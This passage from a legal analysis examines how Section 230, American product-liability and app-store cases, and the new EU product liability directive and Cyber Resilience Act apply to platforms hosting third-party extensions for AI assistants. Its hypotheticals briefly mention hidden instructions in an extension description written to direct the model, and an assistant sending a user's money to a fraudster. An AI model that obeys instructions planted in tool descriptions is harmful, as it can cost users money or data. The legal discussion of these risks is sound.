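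Lawyers have since described many online harms as design defects. In 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was overseeing a large group of suits over social media addiction, examined the apps one feature at a time and asked whether each feature resembled a physical product (Sanchez, *Are Apps Products?*, 2025). Parental controls did, because they work like a lock on a cupboard. She did not accept that the apps as a whole were products, but other trial courts have used her method to treat Uber and Grindr as products.

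The boundary between design and content is still disputed. In 2026, Meta asked a Los Angeles judge to throw out a verdict that it and Google had harmed a young woman's mental health, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Meta argued that she was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms. Courts also disagree about recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), an appeals court held that when TikTok's algorithm recommended a dangerous video to a ten-year-old, the recommendation was TikTok's own expression. Another appeals court had reached the opposite conclusion about Facebook's recommendations in *Force v. Facebook* (2019).

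### Is an extension "information provided by another"?

An AI assistant can probably satisfy the first part of the test. Section 230 covers providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which fairly describes an assistant. It is harder to tell whether the harm came from information that someone else provided. A company loses the immunity if it was responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information. The answer may differ for an extension's description, its code, its output and the action that the agent takes.

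Section 230 most easily protects the platform from claims over an extension's description. Suppose the two-person firm falsely writes in the directory that its extension checks every supplier's bank details. A user who sues the platform for publishing this sentence is treating the platform as the publisher of someone else's words, as Zeran did. The platform's position is weaker if it added a "verified" badge, because the badge is its own statement. If the assistant recommended the extension during a conversation, the outcome might depend on whether the court followed *Anderson* or *Force*. Hidden instructions in a description raise a different problem because they are written for the model. The firm wrote them, but the platform built a system that lets a stranger's text direct a program holding the user's credentials.

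Section 230 does not define "information", so the term could cover code, which is also something another person wrote and sent over the internet. A claim that the platform should have removed a malicious extension looks like a complaint about an editorial decision. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit applied the law to software when it protected a security company that had blocked another firm's program as malware. That ruling helps a platform that removes an extension, but does not settle whether a platform that keeps a harmful one is immune.

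The argument against immunity is that code harms people by running, whether or not anyone reads it. If the platform let a bill-paying extension delete photographs, the user can argue that the permission system was defective, and the platform could have fixed that system without editing the extension. A store's activities beyond hosting may also matter. People suing over casino apps have argued that a store that processes the apps' payments does more than publish them.

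If the firm behind an extension returns a false account balance and the assistant repeats it word for word, the platform can reasonably claim that the information came from someone else. If the model combines the balance with three emails and wrongly concludes that the user owes $5,000, the platform helped to create the error. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, has said that it will not protect ChatGPT's makers when ChatGPT creates unlawful content (Brown, 2026, *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*). The law professor Jess Miers also thinks that AI companies at least partly create what their chatbots write, but she finds it hard to justify liability when a company had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately got around them.

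A defendant could argue that the model itself is the other "provider". The law professor Eugene Volokh objects that anyone libelled by a chatbot would then have nobody to sue. Techdirt's *negligence* archive reports that the Ninth Circuit took a similar approach to a different statute in August 2026, when it held that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under federal hacking law. According to Techdirt's *liability* archive, a Munich court has treated Google's AI search summaries as Google's own content after they falsely linked two publishers to scams. That ruling applied German law, but the summaries had mixed up outside sources much as an assistant might mix up the results of several tools.

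The action is the hardest part to bring under Section 230, because sending $5,000 to a fraudster is not publishing. The platform could reply that a payment order is just a message, and that the fraudster wrote the invoice and the firm wrote the tool. This resembles Meta's argument that other people's content caused the harm. But the assistant chose the tool and filled in the payee, the amount and the date. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit denied immunity to a flat-sharing site that required users to answer questions about their sex and sexual orientation, because the site contributed to the alleged discrimination. An assistant that writes the payee's name into the payment order arguably contributes more to the harm than that site did.

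Claimants choose how to describe their case, and a user who has lost $5,000 will complain about the payment and the missing confirmation screen and say little about the listing. A registry that only points to servers might therefore keep its Section 230 immunity, while an assistant that runs the same extensions might not. This would favour openness in who may distribute extensions, but would give assistants a reason to limit what those extensions can do.

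In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed removing Section 230 protection from generative AI altogether. Brown argues that some companies, especially small ones, would then withdraw useful tools, and that courts should decide case by case. FOSTA gives her prediction some support. But case-by-case decisions leave platforms uncertain for years, and uncertainty was partly why websites overreacted to FOSTA.

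### AI systems as products

Even if a platform loses its immunity, the claimant still needs a legal basis for the claim, such as product liability. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a 14-year-old's suicide, the judge allowed product claims about the design of the Character.AI app, such as its lack of age checks, but not about the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The companies had not asked her to dismiss the case under Section 230, so she did not decide whether it applies.

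*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reported that Character.AI later settled and that courts had rejected Section 230 as a defence for chatbots. In July 2026, Google failed to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Both disputes concern what a company's own AI wrote, so neither shows how a court would treat a third party's add-on. When Sanchez wrote in 2025, no American appeals court had directly decided whether consumer software is a product.

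If a court applied the *Garcia* approach to an agent, the claimant would have to point to a feature of the platform, such as a permission screen that approves every future payment with one click. The claimant would not need to prove that the extension was defective. Like other tort claims, this one would probably not help a user who had lost only money.

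## Control of sales: app stores and online marketplaces

Section 230 protects websites as publishers of what other people post, but app stores and online marketplaces also sell things. Apple decides which apps to allow in its store, collects the money from in-app sales and keeps a share. Amazon may store an outside seller's goods and deliver them in its own boxes. The more of a sale a company handles, the more easily an injured customer can argue that the company was the seller, or at least took part in the sale.

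### What a store controls

| Form of control | What the store can do | What a claimant may argue |
|---|---|---|
| Review | inspect an extension before admitting it | the store knew of the danger, or should have |
| Distribution | decide whether and how users get it | the store supplied the product, as a retailer does |
| Payment | collect users' money or refuse a transaction | the store took part in an unlawful sale |
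| Removal | withdraw it and warn people who have it | the store acted too late or gave a poor warning |
| Commission | keep a share of each sale | the store should give back what it earned from the harm |

A marketplace that warns buyers about a dangerous product can be sued over the warning, even if it is not the product's seller. In December 2015, Amazon stopped hoverboard sales on its site after reports of fires and emailed past buyers. A Tennessee family whose house burned down a month later argued that the email was too vague. In *Fox v. Amazon* (2019), a federal appeals court held that Amazon was not the hoverboard's seller, but that a jury could decide whether it had taken on a duty to warn and carried it out carelessly.

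A company facing a claim over one of these forms of control can exercise that control more carefully or give it up. The second response is missing from the chilling argument. A store that let developers use any payment company they liked would reduce its exposure to claims about payments and become more open.

### Payments for casino chips

Social casino apps imitate slot machines. Players start with free virtual chips, and when those run out they must wait for more or buy them with real money. They can win more chips but can't exchange them for cash. In 2018, the Ninth Circuit held that one such app was illegal gambling under Washington law.

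Players from many states have sued Apple, Google and Meta, which offer these apps in their stores, process the chip purchases and keep a 30 per cent commission. One player estimates that he spent $220,000; a 30 per cent commission on that would be $66,000. The players mainly argue that the companies broke the law by handling the money, regardless of who made the games.

In his first ruling, in 2022, Judge Edward Davila held that Section 230 barred claims that the companies had promoted the apps or helped developers earn more from them, but not claims about payments. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal in 2024 because Davila had ruled on theories rather than specific legal claims. The players then revised their complaints, and the companies again asked him to dismiss them.

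By then the Ninth Circuit had decided *Calise v. Meta* (2024), in which Facebook users sued over scam advertisements. It set out two questions about the legal duty behind a claim:

1. Where does the duty come from? Section 230 bars the claim if the duty comes from the company's role as a publisher, but a duty may instead come from something else, such as a promise.
2. What does the duty require? Section 230 also bars the claim if the company would have to monitor other people's content.

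Under this test, the Facebook users could sue Meta for breaking a promise to moderate advertisements, but not for unjustly profiting from them.

Davila applied the test in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2025), issued on September 30 by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. On the first question, he held that processing payments is an ordinary business activity, like hiring workers or paying taxes. The same gambling laws would apply to PayPal, which is not a publisher.

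On the second point, the companies argued that they would have to look inside each app to know whether a purchase was for gambling. Davila accepted that this might be true if they kept processing payments, but reasoned that they could stop and let developers use outside payment companies. He acknowledged that this might cost each of them "millions if not billions in revenue", but under earlier rulings a company must show that monitoring is its only option, not merely the most profitable one. He left open whether his conclusion would change if giving up payments threatened a company's survival.

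Even so, the companies got most of the claims dismissed, as Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Shed Bulk of Claims Over Casino App Commissions* (2025) reported. The reasons were unrelated to Section 230. California has a long-standing policy against letting courts settle gambling disputes. Many other states let gamblers recover losses only from the "winner", and the stores earn the same commission whether a player wins or loses. The racketeering claims failed partly because processing payments did not amount to helping direct the casinos. Apple still faces consumer protection claims from outside California, and Google and Meta also face a few claims for gambling losses.

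### The appeals

Davila invited an immediate appeal, partly because he had doubts about *Calise*. *Calise* seems to bar any claim that would require monitoring, yet it let users enforce Meta's promise to moderate advertisements, which Meta could hardly keep without monitoring them. Davila also found no precedent on how to decide whether monitoring is necessary, and wrote that another court might have disagreed with him. The Ninth Circuit accepted the appeals (No. 25-7916 for Google and Meta, No. 25-7917 for Apple).

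Apple (2026) argues that publishers have always collected money for a work, kept a share and passed the rest to its creator, and that it does the same. Google (2026) adds that selling books is part of publishing, even though a bookshop could hire another firm to run its till. In the *Plaintiffs-Appellees' Response Brief* (2026), the players' lawyers at Edelson PC reply that a bookshop that sells croissants in its café does not publish them.

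The two sides also disagree about *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit let the city bar rental websites from processing bookings for unregistered homes. The sites could check the city's register and refuse a booking without removing any listing. Apple points out that there is no official register of lawful games, so it would have to inspect the apps themselves. Edelson PC answers that the stores could examine only requests to sell casino chips and refuse them without removing the apps.

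The privacy group EPIC supports the players, but its *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center as Amicus Curiae* (2026) accepts that taking payment for a book or a podcast might count as publishing. The brief compares the casino purchases to a slot machine that a bookseller installed in the shop. On this view, a platform that charged $2 for the two-person firm's bill-paying extension might be publishing it, but an assistant that used the extension to send $5,000 to a fraudster would not be publishing anything.

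The appeals still appear to be pending. EPIC's *In re*, a web page about the litigation, lists no decision, and the last document it lists is EPIC's brief of July 17, 2026.

The Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026 that Section 230 does not protect a company from being sued, so Meta could not immediately appeal a judge's refusal to apply the law, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. The casino appeals could go ahead early because Davila had certified the question for review. But he declined to pause the case during the appeals, so the companies may have to keep spending money on it.

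App stores still win some cases under Section 230. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that in September 2026 another federal judge in California dismissed a suit accusing Google of advertising its store as safe while it carried cryptocurrency scam apps. The judge let the claimants revise their complaint. Davila had written that claims about a company's own false statements generally fall outside Section 230, so stores cannot easily predict which of their activities the law protects.

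### Predictions about openness

The companies and their supporters predict that stores will become less open if Davila's ruling stands. Apple expects stores to remove lawful content to avoid risk, and companies to have less reason to build new platforms or invest in monitoring. Google expects lawsuits against other services that charge for outsiders' work, such as podcasts on Spotify and newsletters on Substack. The industry association CCIA predicts in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2026) that stores would face an "impossible choice": judge millions of apps under the laws of 50 states and thousands of local governments, or give up most paid content.

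The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents app developers, makes the most specific predictions. It expects stores to add more layers of review or to stop processing payments. About 85 per cent of apps charge users nothing, and the association says that commissions from large gaming companies help pay for the services those apps receive. If stores lost that money, they might charge small developers instead. They might also limit their services to companies large enough to indemnify them. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple provided more than half of the association's funding, so its views may not represent small developers in general.

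The players and EPIC, by contrast, expect stores to keep the apps and refuse only illegal chip purchases. EPIC points out that ordinary payment companies have had procedures for blocking illegal gambling transactions for well over a decade. Apple also tells developers that it reviews every app, so it could look for casinos during those reviews.

Neither side offers measurements. EPIC notes that rental sites and social networks survived earlier Ninth Circuit rulings that denied them immunity, including *HomeAway*, but it does not count what those sites removed, and a site can survive while removing a great deal. The industry's prediction about indemnities has better historical support, since implant suppliers demanded them from their customers. But those suppliers could not easily separate risky sales from safe ones, whereas an app store can refuse to sell chips and still sell crossword subscriptions.

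TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that supports Apple, argues that the players would lose even without Section 230, because offering the same payment service to every developer does not make a company an accomplice to those who misuse it. It cites three recent Supreme Court decisions, including one from March 2026 that overturned a billion-dollar verdict against an internet provider over its customers' copyright infringement. If TechFreedom is right, the stores' main cost would be legal fees, which might not be enough to cause the upheaval that the other briefs predict.

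### Why app stores are closed

Some developers would welcome one of the changes that the Association for Competitive Technology fears. In August 2020, Epic Games added its own payment system to *Fortnite* to avoid 30 per cent commissions. Apple and Google removed the game from their stores, and Epic sued both under competition law.

Apple defended its App Store rules as a way to protect users and to get paid for its technology. In *Epic Games v. Apple* (2021), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted these reasons as legitimate and rejected most of Epic's claims, and the Ninth Circuit largely agreed in 2023. But Gonzalez Rogers also found that the store had operating margins above 75 per cent and that Apple had not based its 30 per cent commission on its costs. Commissions therefore gave Apple a strong reason to keep control of payments, even if security was also a real reason.

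Apple lets Mac users install software from almost anywhere, but in most countries iPhone users can install apps only through Apple's store. Apple sells both products under the same American liability law, so that law alone cannot explain the difference. An Apple executive testified that Macs had an unacceptable amount of malware and that phones needed stronger protection. The judge found this plausible but noted that the criticism of Macs seemed to have emerged for the first time at trial.

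In *Epic Games v. Google*, a jury found in December 2023 that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly over Android app distribution. The evidence included deals in which Google gave money or other benefits to game developers and phone makers that might otherwise have supported rival stores. Fear of lawsuits over harmful apps can't explain those deals, because a company worried about such lawsuits would have welcomed risky apps moving to rival stores.

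The timing also counts against the liability explanation. When Apple opened its store in 2008, Section 230 already gave websites broad protection. In the casino case, Apple and Google argue that Section 230 protects them even when they process payments. If they always believed this, liability can't have been their main reason for insisting on their own payment systems. They may still have worried that a court would disagree, as Davila later did.

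### What happened when regulators opened the stores

Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to let American developers tell users about other ways to pay. In January 2024, Apple allowed links to outside websites but charged a commission of up to 27 per cent on purchases made through them. Developers also had to pay another company to process the payments, so most had little to gain. In April 2025, the judge held Apple in contempt after internal documents showed that it had designed the system to protect its revenue. She barred Apple from taking any commission on these purchases. In December 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but said Apple might be entitled to some payment.

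The 27 per cent commission is strong evidence against a liability motive. A company worried about being sued for processing payments would want other companies to process them, and would not charge developers nearly as much for using those companies.

The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large technology platforms, forced Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU from March 2024. Apple introduced a fee of 50 euro cents for each installation beyond an app's first million in a year. The fee did not reflect the risk of harm, because it was the same for a torch app as for an app that moved money.

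Apple kept a basic safety check, called notarisation, for apps from every source. Apple also initially required anyone opening a store to provide a €1 million letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay, so that the store could support its users and developers. A company worried about insolvent partners might well ask for such a guarantee, but the requirement was a large barrier for small firms. Apple later added another way to qualify.

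In February 2025, one of the new stores advertised a pornography app as approved by Apple because the app had passed notarisation. Apple replied that it did not approve of the app and had to allow it under EU law. Checking an extension for malware can make users think the platform has endorsed it, which may give a cautious platform a reason to check less.

### Telling a real fear from a convenient one

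An AI company that removes outside extensions may blame the risk of lawsuits, and users will find it hard to tell whether this is true. Several kinds of evidence would help:

- **Timing:** A company that fears liability should change its rules after a lawsuit, a ruling or a new law, as Craigslist did over FOSTA.
- **Which extensions it restricts:** It should start with those that can injure people or lose their money. If it blocks a rival's calendar extension but keeps unreviewed payment tools, it probably has another motive.
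- **How it treats makers who can pay:** It should be more willing to admit an extension when the maker has good insurance or can honour an indemnity.
- **What it offers instead:** A company is usually more exposed to lawsuits over its own products than over other people's. Replacing an outside tool with its own therefore reduces its legal risk only if its own tool is a good deal safer.
- **What its managers wrote beforehand:** Internal documents did more to establish Apple's motive for the 27 per cent commission than anything the company said in public.

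A company can have more than one motive for closing its platform. Concern about liability might be too small to make it close the platform on its own, but large enough to tip the decision when closing would also bring in more commissions. Comparing countries or products with different liability rules but similar commissions would help separate the two motives.

### Amazon and its absent sellers

Amazon is a better test of the chilling argument than the app stores, because courts did increase its liability for third-party sellers' products. Angela Bolger bought a replacement laptop battery on Amazon from Lenoge, a Hong Kong company selling under the name E-Life. The battery exploded and burned her severely. Lenoge never appeared in court, so Amazon was the only defendant likely to pay.

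In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a battery that Bolger bought from a third-party seller on its site. Amazon had stored the battery in its warehouse, taken Bolger's payment, shipped the battery in Amazon packaging and controlled the seller's contact with her. The court called Amazon "pivotal in bringing the product here to the consumer". It also held that Section 230 did not protect Amazon, because Bolger's claim depended on Amazon's role in the sale, not on what the listing said.

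*Loomis v. Amazon* (2021) went further. Kisha Loomis was burned when a hoverboard she had bought caught fire. The seller had arranged delivery, so Amazon had never held the product, but another California appeals court still allowed her strict liability claim. Judge John Wiley wrote separately that Amazon was well placed to reduce accidents at a reasonable cost, for instance by dealing only with responsible sellers.

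Courts in other states disagreed.

| Case | Product | Did Amazon store and ship it? | Could Amazon be strictly liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bolger* (California, 2020) | laptop battery | yes | yes |
| *Loomis* (California, 2021) | hoverboard | no | yes |
| *Stiner* (Ohio, 2020) | caffeine powder | no | no |
| *McMillan* (Texas, 2021) | remote control with a small battery | yes | no |

In Texas, a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control sold on Amazon, and the Chinese seller could not be found. The Texas Supreme Court held that Amazon was not a seller under state law because it had never owned the remote. In these four cases, the result depended on the state, not on how much Amazon had done. After *Loomis*, Amazon could not have escaped liability in California by closing its warehouses to outside sellers, so the ruling gave it little reason to give up control.

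The federal regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, used a different law. In July 2024, it ruled unanimously that Amazon was a "distributor" of goods it stored and shipped for outside sellers, and so was responsible for recalling dangerous ones. The case covered more than 400,000 items, including carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound, hairdryers without protection against electric shock, and children's nightwear that broke flammability rules. Amazon had argued it was only a logistics company. It had already stopped the sales, notified buyers and given them credit, but the Commission considered these steps inadequate. A final order in January 2025 required further notices and refunds. Amazon sued in March 2025 to overturn the order.

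### How Amazon responded

On August 10, 2021, less than four months after *Loomis*, Amazon announced that it would compensate customers for injuries or property damage caused by defective products from outside sellers. From September 1, it would pay valid claims of up to $1,000 itself, without asking the sellers to repay it. Amazon said such claims made up more than 80 per cent of cases. It might also pay larger claims if a seller did not respond or rejected a claim that Amazon considered valid.

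Amazon tightened its insurance rule on the same date. It had required sellers to buy liability insurance if their monthly sales stayed above $10,000 for three months in a row, and it now required this after a single month above that amount. The policy had to cover at least $1 million per incident and name Amazon as an additional insured, so it could protect Amazon as well as the seller. Amazon also introduced a network of insurers to help sellers find cover.

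This is evidence against premise 3 of the chilling argument, that a platform cannot cheaply sort extensions or charge for their risk. Amazon left much of the sorting to insurers, who can charge more to cover lithium batteries than tea towels. It also exempted small sellers from the insurance requirement, so an uninsured seller's product could still cause a serious injury. Amazon promised to consider larger claims in those cases, which gave customers some protection but did not guarantee payment.

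The insurance rule may have discouraged some sellers. Suppose, for illustration, that a policy costs $600 a year. For a business that sells $11,000 of goods every month, the premium is less than half a per cent of annual sales. But for a business that sells $11,000 of Christmas decorations in December and $1,000 a month for the rest of the year, the premium is 2.7 per cent of annual sales, which could be much of its profit.

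Overall, Amazon did not close its marketplace to outside sellers. According to its financial reports, they accounted for 54 per cent of items sold in the quarter of the *Bolger* decision and 62 per cent in the last quarter of 2024. Amazon's annual revenue from services to these sellers rose from about $80 billion in 2020 to $156 billion in 2024. These figures count against premise 4, that closing is a platform's cheapest response to liability. But the figures could be the same if large sellers had grown while many small ones left, so they don't show that entry remained equally easy for everyone.

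Amazon had also been checking new sellers for other reasons, mainly to stop counterfeiters. It reported stopping 6 million attempts by suspected bad actors to open accounts in 2020, 2.5 million in 2021 and 800,000 in 2022. Amazon attributes the fall to deterrence. The totals do not show how many honest sellers it turned away by mistake.

Liability can also reduce openness by driving out smaller platforms. In August 2020, California's legislature considered a bill to make online marketplaces strictly liable for defective products. Amazon offered to support the bill if it covered all marketplaces, whatever their business model. Etsy and eBay, which don't run warehouses like Amazon's, opposed the bill, and it failed. Amazon may have wanted fair treatment, but it could also afford the extra cost more easily than its rivals.

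Amazon's experience applies less well to AI platforms that earn little from each extension. Amazon takes a fee on every sale, so it had plenty of revenue to lose and could pay small claims out of it. An AI company that gives extensions away collects no such fee. Insurance would also help with fewer of its losses, because an ordinary liability policy covers a visitor's injuries when a robot knocks them down the steps, but usually doesn't cover money that an assistant sends to a fraudster.

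## Consent: the European rule that approving an add-on can create liability

American courts disagreed about whether Amazon was responsible for products that third parties sold on its site. The European Union has adopted a common rule for products that combine components from several companies, including software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes a manufacturer liable for a third party's defective component if the manufacturer authorised or consented to the component's connection with its product. An AI company that approves an extension might therefore become strictly liable for its defects.

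The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, calls it a complete overhaul of the 1985 law it replaces.

### Software as a product

Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. Its developer is a manufacturer, and so is a company that sells someone else's software under its own name. Under the same rule, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a business that puts its brand on an agent is liable for the agent's defects.

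Liability is strict, so the claimant must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner used it exclusively for work;
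- destruction or corruption of data that the owner did not use for work.

Under the old law, victims bore the first €500 of any property damage. The new law has no such threshold, so small losses could add up for a platform with millions of users. A company cannot use its terms of service to exclude or cap its liability.

Products already on the market stay under the old law, but a software update can make one count as a new product. An update that lets an assistant launched in 2025 pay bills might do this if the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee the change and the change adds a new hazard.

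### What counts as consent

For an AI platform, the assistant is the product and an extension is a component, a term that covers anything that forms part of the product or connects to it. If a defective extension causes damage, the platform is liable alongside the extension's maker, provided the connection was within the "manufacturer's control". The connection was within the platform's control if the platform made it or supplied the extension itself, or if it "authorises or consents to" an outsider doing either.

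The directive opens with recitals, numbered notes that explain its articles. Recital 18 lists three things that do not by themselves amount to consent: making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands, and not prohibiting a component. But a manufacturer does consent if it presents another company's component as part of its product. In recital 50's example, a smart television is advertised as including a video app that the buyer has to download from another company's website. The television's maker is still liable for defects in the app.

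Europe's consent test is easier to meet than the substantial participation that the American component parts doctrine requires. A platform that consented to an extension can be liable even if it did not contribute to the fault.

| Design | Is the extension within the platform's control? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Open connection standard: users enter the address of any MCP server | almost certainly not | whether the platform also encouraged this particular connection |
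| Unreviewed directory | probably not | the platform may be supplying the extension if it hosts and installs the code |
| Reviewed directory | probably | a court may decide that a basic safety check is not consent |
| Extension presented as part of the assistant | yes | none for the consent test |

The reviewed directory is the hardest case. The platform's approval clearly authorises a connection if nothing can connect to the assistant without it. But if users can also connect unreviewed extensions themselves, the platform can argue that its review decides only what appears in the directory. Allowing unreviewed extensions may therefore reduce a platform's liability for those it has reviewed.

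A court could also disagree with recital 18, because recitals help judges interpret a directive but cannot override its articles, and the article on control contains none of the three exceptions. Under the second part of that article, a manufacturer also has control while it can supply software updates. Recital 19 treats this as a rule about how long the manufacturer remains responsible for its own product, but a claimant might argue that the maker of an updatable assistant controls everything that connects to it. That reading would make recital 18 almost pointless, so the argument will probably fail.

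### Directories and absent makers

A directory's operator may also be liable as if it were a distributor, even if it has no assistant of its own. The directive treats an online marketplace this way if it presents a product so that an average consumer would think the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was providing it. The victim can then ask the marketplace to name a manufacturer, importer or other responsible company in the EU, and the marketplace is liable only if it fails to do so within a month. A distributor can also meet the request by naming its own supplier.

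This gives a directory a reason to verify who its extension makers are and whether they have a representative in Europe, but much less reason to inspect their code. A cautious directory might not list a two-person firm in Texas until the firm found a European representative, which would be a modest loss of openness.

The rules are stricter for companies that handle physical goods. A business that stores and ships a product is liable if the manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or authorised representative there. Under such a rule, Angela Bolger could have recovered damages from Amazon for the exploding laptop battery without having to argue over whether Amazon was a seller. Software directories do not store or ship physical goods, so this rule is unlikely to apply to them.

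### Proof and defences

A victim who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. The court must then presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

Another presumption may matter more for AI. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the victim need only show that this is likely. One of the directive's examples is a victim who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

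Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they released the product. They lose this defence when the defect comes from software within their control. An MCP server's developer can change a tool after a platform has approved it, so a platform that consented to the connection could be liable for a flaw that did not exist when it reviewed the tool. A single check before listing would give the platform little protection.

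A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This defence is unlikely to help with prompt injection, because AI companies already warn users about it. The manufacturer owes no less compensation if an attacker exploited the defect, but the victim's own negligence can reduce the amount, for instance if they failed to install a security update. The courts will have to decide whether clicking "Allow always" counts as negligence.

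### Does the rule discourage review?

Suppose the bill-paying extension has a million European users and, without a review, would erase 400 families' photographs in a year. Recovering them would cost $2,000 per family, or $800,000 in total. The two-person firm pays its $200,000, and the victims bear the other $600,000. The platform pays nothing if it has not consented to the extension and its own assistant is sound.

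Suppose the platform spends $40,000 on a review that prevents half the losses, and a court treats the review as consent. The firm pays $200,000 of the remaining $400,000 loss, and the platform pays the rest. The review has saved families $400,000 but cost the platform $240,000. *Stratton Oakmont* created a similar problem for online forums that moderated their users' posts.

Under the directive, a platform may be able to avoid some of its liability by not screening, whereas in Hua and Spier's model it is liable whether or not it screens.

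The comparison changes if the assistant may itself be defective. Courts must consider its cybersecurity and the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it, and a warning does not make an unsafe product safe. A family could therefore argue that no assistant should let an unknown add-on permanently delete files, whether or not the assistant's maker consented to that add-on. If this argument succeeds, the platform that skipped the review owes the whole unpaid $600,000. On these figures, the review is worth its cost to the platform if it thinks the argument has more than a 40 per cent chance of success.

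The platform could instead keep deleted files in a recycle bin for 30 days, which would cost less than either option. Under recital 20, people who can get their data back at no cost have not necessarily suffered a material loss, so most of these claims would disappear. The platform could then accept extensions from anyone. Under the directive, making the assistant safer in this way reduces the platform's liability more reliably than review does, because it works under either argument.

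How a platform checks extensions may matter too. Approving each extension before listing it looks more like authorisation, whereas allowing all extensions except those found to contain malware looks more like "not prohibiting" them than consenting to them. If courts draw that line, the directive will discourage approved lists but not blocklists. That would favour openness, although a blocklist can't exclude a dangerous extension until someone has noticed the danger.

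The directive could also make closed platforms more careful. A company that approves every extension would find it hard to deny that it consented to them, so it would be liable for their defects as well as benefiting commercially from control. No court has yet applied these provisions to an AI platform, so we don't yet know whether companies will review more, review less, or close their platforms.

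### Skills and remote servers

Some extensions don't fit clearly into the directive's categories. Software is a product, but information and "the mere source code of software" are not. A skill that contains only written instructions may therefore not be a product, though it could still be a component, because a component can be any intangible item. If the platform consented to the skill, both the platform and the skill's author might be liable for it. If the platform did not consent, the victim might have no claim against the author, because recital 36 allows a claim against a component's maker only where the component is itself a product. The victim would then have to show that the assistant was defective for following such instructions.

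When an MCP server runs on its maker's own machines, the user may be receiving a service rather than software. The directive does not cover services as such, but it does cover a digital service that a product needs for one of its functions, if that service is within the manufacturer's control. The law firm Freshfields suggests that a service differs from software in that it transmits data continuously or regularly, which would make many MCP servers services.

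The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* identifies three possible routes to liability: the online offering is itself software, its provider uses software to supply a service, or the offering is a service related to a software product. Only the third clearly depends on the platform's control, so if the platform never consented to the add-on, a claimant would prefer one of the first two.

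### Open-source extensions and small makers

The directive exempts free and open-source software, whose code anyone may use, change and redistribute, when its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts a free bill-paying extension in a public code repository is not liable under the directive for its defects, and neither is someone who merely contributes code to such a project. Non-profit organisations normally have the same protection.

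The exemption ends if the maker charges for the software, or supplies it in exchange for personal data and uses the data for anything beyond improving its security, compatibility or interoperability. It is less clear whether the exemption covers software that a business gives away. In the article *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Januschewsky, an Austrian consultant who builds his own apps, suspects that a free tool on a company's website would fall outside it. The directive partly supports him, because a free product still counts if the company supplies it as part of its business.

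A company that builds the hobbyist's extension into a commercial assistant is liable for the extension's defects. The company chose the software, earns money from the finished product and can test it, whereas the hobbyist may not know who is using the code. Without this rule, a company could avoid liability by assembling its product from free parts. But under the directive, the company has no one to share the cost of compensation with, so it may prefer to build in extensions from businesses that can pay and leave hobbyists to connect theirs through the open standard.

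The directive also helps small software firms that are not exempt. A platform that has paid a victim can normally claim some of the money back from the maker of the defective component, unless the maker was a small or very small business and the two had agreed to waive that right. The victim can still sue either of them. A waiver would let the two-person firm supply a platform without risking bankruptcy from the platform's claim, but the platform has to agree, and it may prefer a contract that makes the firm repay everything.

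### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU regulation on the security of hardware and software, and most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer must exercise due diligence when it integrates a third-party component, including non-commercial open-source software, so that the component does not compromise the product's security. It might check that the component receives regular updates, search databases for known vulnerabilities, or run its own tests. If it finds a vulnerability, it must tell whoever makes or maintains the component and address it.

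This duty resembles a negligence standard, because a platform that checked an extension properly but missed a well-hidden flaw has complied with the Act, though it may still owe damages under the product liability directive. If the platform did not check, the victim may be able to use that breach to have the court presume a defect. Both laws therefore give a platform a reason to review any extension it has decided to build in.

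Neither law clearly requires the platform to review extensions that users connect for themselves. But the Act requires manufacturers to limit the ways an attacker could get into the product, including through its external interfaces. An assistant that gave every MCP server access to all the user's files might break this rule even if its maker had integrated none of the servers. The Act does not cover every online service, so a purely web-based assistant may fall outside it.

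### Three harms under the directive

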